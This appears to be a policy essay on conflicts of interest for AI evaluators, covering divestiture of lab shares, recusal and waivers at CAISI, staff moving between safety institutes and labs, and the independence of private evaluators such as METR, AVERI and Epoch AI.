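An employee of a listed company can sell her shares in minutes. A private lab usually controls any sale of its shares, including through tender offers, which often come only once or twice a year. The lab can therefore influence how soon a former employee who becomes a government tester sells the shares that disqualify her from testing its models.

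American law lets a federal employee defer capital gains tax on shares her agency requires her to sell. She must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before she sells, then put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. She owes no tax on the gain until she sells those investments. Special government employees and contractors cannot get a certificate, and the relief does not cover gains taxed as wages, such as those from some stock options.

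A stock market listing such as Anthropic's would make all this easier once the initial ban on sales ended, often after about six months. The small-holding exemptions would also begin to apply. After a listing, though, a tester who sold shares because she had seen an unpublished result could be guilty of insider trading, so she should sell before she gets access to any results.

### A researcher with $5 million in shares

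Suppose a researcher left a private lab last month, and CAISI now offers her a full-time job testing that lab's models. She owns shares in the lab worth $5 million, most of her wealth. They were worth $500,000 when she received them and paid tax on them, so her gain is $4.5 million.

If she sold her shares without a certificate, she would owe about $1.07 million in federal tax, at 23.8 per cent, and might owe state tax too. With a certificate, she could postpone the federal tax. But she normally has to be a federal employee before she can get one, so she would still own the shares on her first day. The next tender offer might be six months away. If the lab let her sell sooner to a private buyer who wanted a 20 per cent discount, she would receive $4 million. The certificate would postpone the tax on that sale but would not compensate her for the $1 million discount.

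Recusal costs her nothing directly, but CAISI loses a quarter of her work if it divides its testing equally among four developers. The real loss is larger, because she knows most about the quarter she cannot do. If CAISI's lawyers decide that tests of rival models also affect her shares, she cannot do any testing.

CAISI could instead limit a former lab employee's job to general research, such as finding better ways to detect when a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. She could try these methods on older models that anyone can download. CAISI would then have to hire someone else to do the testing, and she could not supervise that person's work on her old lab.

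A waiver is probably the worst choice, though it looks simplest. The official who appoints her would have to state in writing that her financial interest was not large enough to be likely to affect her integrity. One factor is the size of the holding relative to her other assets, so a $5 million stake might be acceptable for a billionaire but not for her. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a wealthy investor who was its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, partly because his remaining stakes were a small share of his assets. Anyone can ask for a copy of a waiver, so the lab's competitors would soon know about hers.

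A more generous waiver exists for special government employees on advisory committees. The agency can weigh its need for the person against the conflict of interest, and consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified. A former lab employee might get this waiver, but she would be serving on a committee, not testing models.

| Option | Cost to the researcher | Cost to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
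| Sell in the next tender offer | Any later rise in the shares; tax postponed | About six months without her work on that lab |
| Sell privately at a discount | $1 million, plus any later rise in the shares | A shorter wait, if the lab consents |
| Recuse | Nothing directly | A quarter of her testing work, or all of it |
| Narrow the job | Less influence | A second salary for somebody to do the testing |
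| Waiver | Public attention to her finances | Probable refusal; less trust in her results if granted |

CAISI would do best to combine these options. It could make the offer conditional on her selling her shares, help her get the certificate in her first week, and assign her general research until the tender offer. After the sale, she could test other labs' models. During her first year away from her old lab, CAISI could let her explain that lab's methods to colleagues if its ethics official authorises this, while someone else writes the findings. If the lab refused to let her sell, she could stay in the narrower job, and CAISI should tell Congress about the refusal.

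She could also give the shares to charity. Putting them in a blind trust would not help at first, because she would know what was in it.

### Assigning work and planning for departure

A federal employee can often recuse herself by not taking part, without putting anything in writing. This is too informal for a small technical team, where colleagues share test results over lunch and in common folders. The agency should write down which companies and models she must avoid, tell her colleagues, and block her access to the files. In a similar example in the Federal Register, a regulator's chief lawyer has delegated certain cases, but staff will assume the lawyer is still involved unless told otherwise.

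Planning for a former lab employee's departure should start when she arrives. Section 208 applies as soon as she begins negotiating with a possible employer, and the impartiality rules apply earlier. For example, an education official who has sent a CV to a university needs permission to review that university's grant application. Staff who file public financial reports must also notify an ethics official of any negotiations within three business days of starting them. Many testers would be too junior for that rule to cover them, so a testing institute should adopt a policy that extends it to all staff.

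These rules are harder to apply when there are only a few possible employers. A tester who sends her CV to three labs may have to stop testing all three. The regulations let an agency put her on leave if her job search prevents her from doing her main work, but moving her to general research for her last few months would often be more useful. The studies of credit analysts and broadcasting regulators found signs of leniency in that same period. Even after a company rejects her, the agency can keep her off cases involving that company if people might reasonably doubt her impartiality.

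An evaluator who leaves government can never represent anyone before it on a specific matter involving the government and particular parties if she worked substantially on that matter. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under her official responsibility during her last year. Neither these bans nor the one-year cooling-off rule for senior officials stops her from taking a job at a lab. Her knowledge of that lab's rivals is a bigger concern, since she may have tested all their unreleased models. An exit interview is a good time to remind her that she must not reveal their trade secrets.

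For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need approval to take a new job, depending on their seniority and work. EU officials must tell their institution about any job they take within two years of leaving, and it can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

### Appointments at CAISI

Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024 caused the first big dispute over a former insider at the American institute. In March that year, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, were threatening to resign because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department named him head of AI safety in April anyway, and no wave of resignations seems to have followed.

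The critics said much less about his ties to the labs. He had left OpenAI three years earlier, but until he took the federal post he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trusteeship was the more serious issue because he was about to oversee tests of Anthropic's models. He gave it up, which was the right remedy, though recusing himself from testing Anthropic's models for a year would have been reasonable too.

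Two years later, Collin Burns probably lost the directorship because of his lab ties. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign over his past work at Anthropic. A Commerce official gives a different account in The Daily Signal, saying that Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall instead.

Both accounts could be true, since the department could have chosen Fall because the White House objected. The department has given no other reason, and the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so the Post's explanation is the most likely. Conflict-of-interest law did not require this outcome, because Burns could have sold any shares he owned and stayed out of Anthropic matters for a year. However, a director who cannot deal with one of the main developers is much less useful than a tester with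 the same restriction.

Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, had not worked for a frontier developer. He resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and nothing suggests that lab ties were a factor. Arvind Raman, who had become director of the parent institute only on 30 June, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

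By then, the anonymous reports that staff had to answer informally to a White House office had raised a different question about independence. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. ABC News reported that others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders could hardly detect one while the centre publishes no research.

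A recruit who takes a 90% pay cut to work for the public will want to know who her boss is and whether anyone will read her results. In November 2026, CAISI could not give her a firm answer to either question.

### UK AISI's recruits and the officials who moved to labs

UK AISI has put former insiders in some of its most senior posts. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance team, and Christopher Summerfield joined as a research director after working at DeepMind. The institute's larger budget and freedom to hire foreign nationals probably helped it recruit them, as did steady support from ministers of both main parties.

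Because so many of the institute's leaders used to work with lab staff, it needs people with other backgrounds to review its judgements. The British system relies more on declarations and managers' decisions than on criminal law, so outsiders usually cannot tell who was recused from which test. Publishing a list of recusals, without confidential details, would easily fix this.

Staff also move from public agencies to labs. Jasmine Wang went from UK AISI to OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. She had negotiated the agreement that gave the institute early access to Anthropic's models. Nobody appears to have produced evidence that she favoured the company, but her move shows why an agency should record who took part in each agreement.

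Some of the people labs recruit helped shape AI policy without testing models. Rishi Sunak, whose government set up the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The committee that then vetted such jobs told him not to lobby the government for the company. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. A year earlier, Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had co-led the expert report for the state's governor that influenced SB 53. Because he was not a regulator, the rules for departing officials would have done little to restrict the move.

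### Evaluators founded by former insiders

The federal conflict rules do not cover private evaluators. An evaluator's staff could own shares in a company they test without breaking section 208, so anyone who uses the results has to rely on the evaluator's own policies and disclosures.

METR's founder and head, Beth Barnes, is a former OpenAI researcher. The group relies on donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic scheme linked to the TED conferences. METR's published policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The policy removes the most obvious reason to please a company, but METR still has a reason to protect its access.

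The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is less vulnerable to pressure from any one developer. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, launched it in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier developers, but it does not audit them itself. Fortune reported at the time that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. Its donors included current and former lab employees below executive level, a company that insures AI systems, and Coefficient Giving.

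AVERI does not grade models, so these donors are not buying a good grade. But the insurer would gain if audits became common, and lab employees may own shares in companies that a strict standard would hurt or help. AVERI could disclose which labs its donors work for without naming the donors. More groups will face the same question if Anthropic lists its shares, since some of its staff have pledged to give a lot of their stock to charity. A safety nonprofit that expects those gifts has a financial reason to hope the share price does not fall.

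Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, created a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not reveal the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, because its contract had forbidden earlier disclosure. Some mathematicians who had written problems for the test had not known about the funding. Because of the late disclosure, many people stopped trusting the score, though it may have been genuine. Evaluators should refuse any contract that stops them from naming their funders.

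A policy on donations does not cover shares that staff kept from earlier jobs. Financial auditing has a much stricter standard for shareholdings than the federal government does. American rules bar people who work on a company's audit from directly owning any of its shares, however few. METR and similar groups could adopt that rule for everyone who works on an evaluation, and publish the exceptions they make for people who cannot yet sell.

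Friendships are harder to regulate. Critics argue that evaluators and the labs' safety teams belong to one small circle that shares donors, housemates and beliefs about AI, and that its members will be too lenient with one another. This criticism has some basis. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre, and he now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Some political opponents of evaluators make nearly the opposite complaint, that people in this circle exaggerate the dangers of AI and want to slow the industry down.

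METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against the charge that evaluators are too gentle with the labs, but METR has also admitted that it worries about discouraging companies from future investigations, which supports the charge. A reviewer with no ties to the labs, perhaps from aviation safety or financial auditing, could read each draft and publish a short note on whether its conclusions seemed too soft or too harsh.

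The last problem is that assessors may later take jobs at the labs they assess, and auditing again has a rule that evaluators could copy. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. An evaluator could decline to assess a lab's models for a year after the lab hired the evaluator's lead assessor for a senior safety post. This would give labs a reason not to poach assessors, which no current rule does. It might also deprive the public of a good evaluation, so a small evaluator would need another organization ready to take over.
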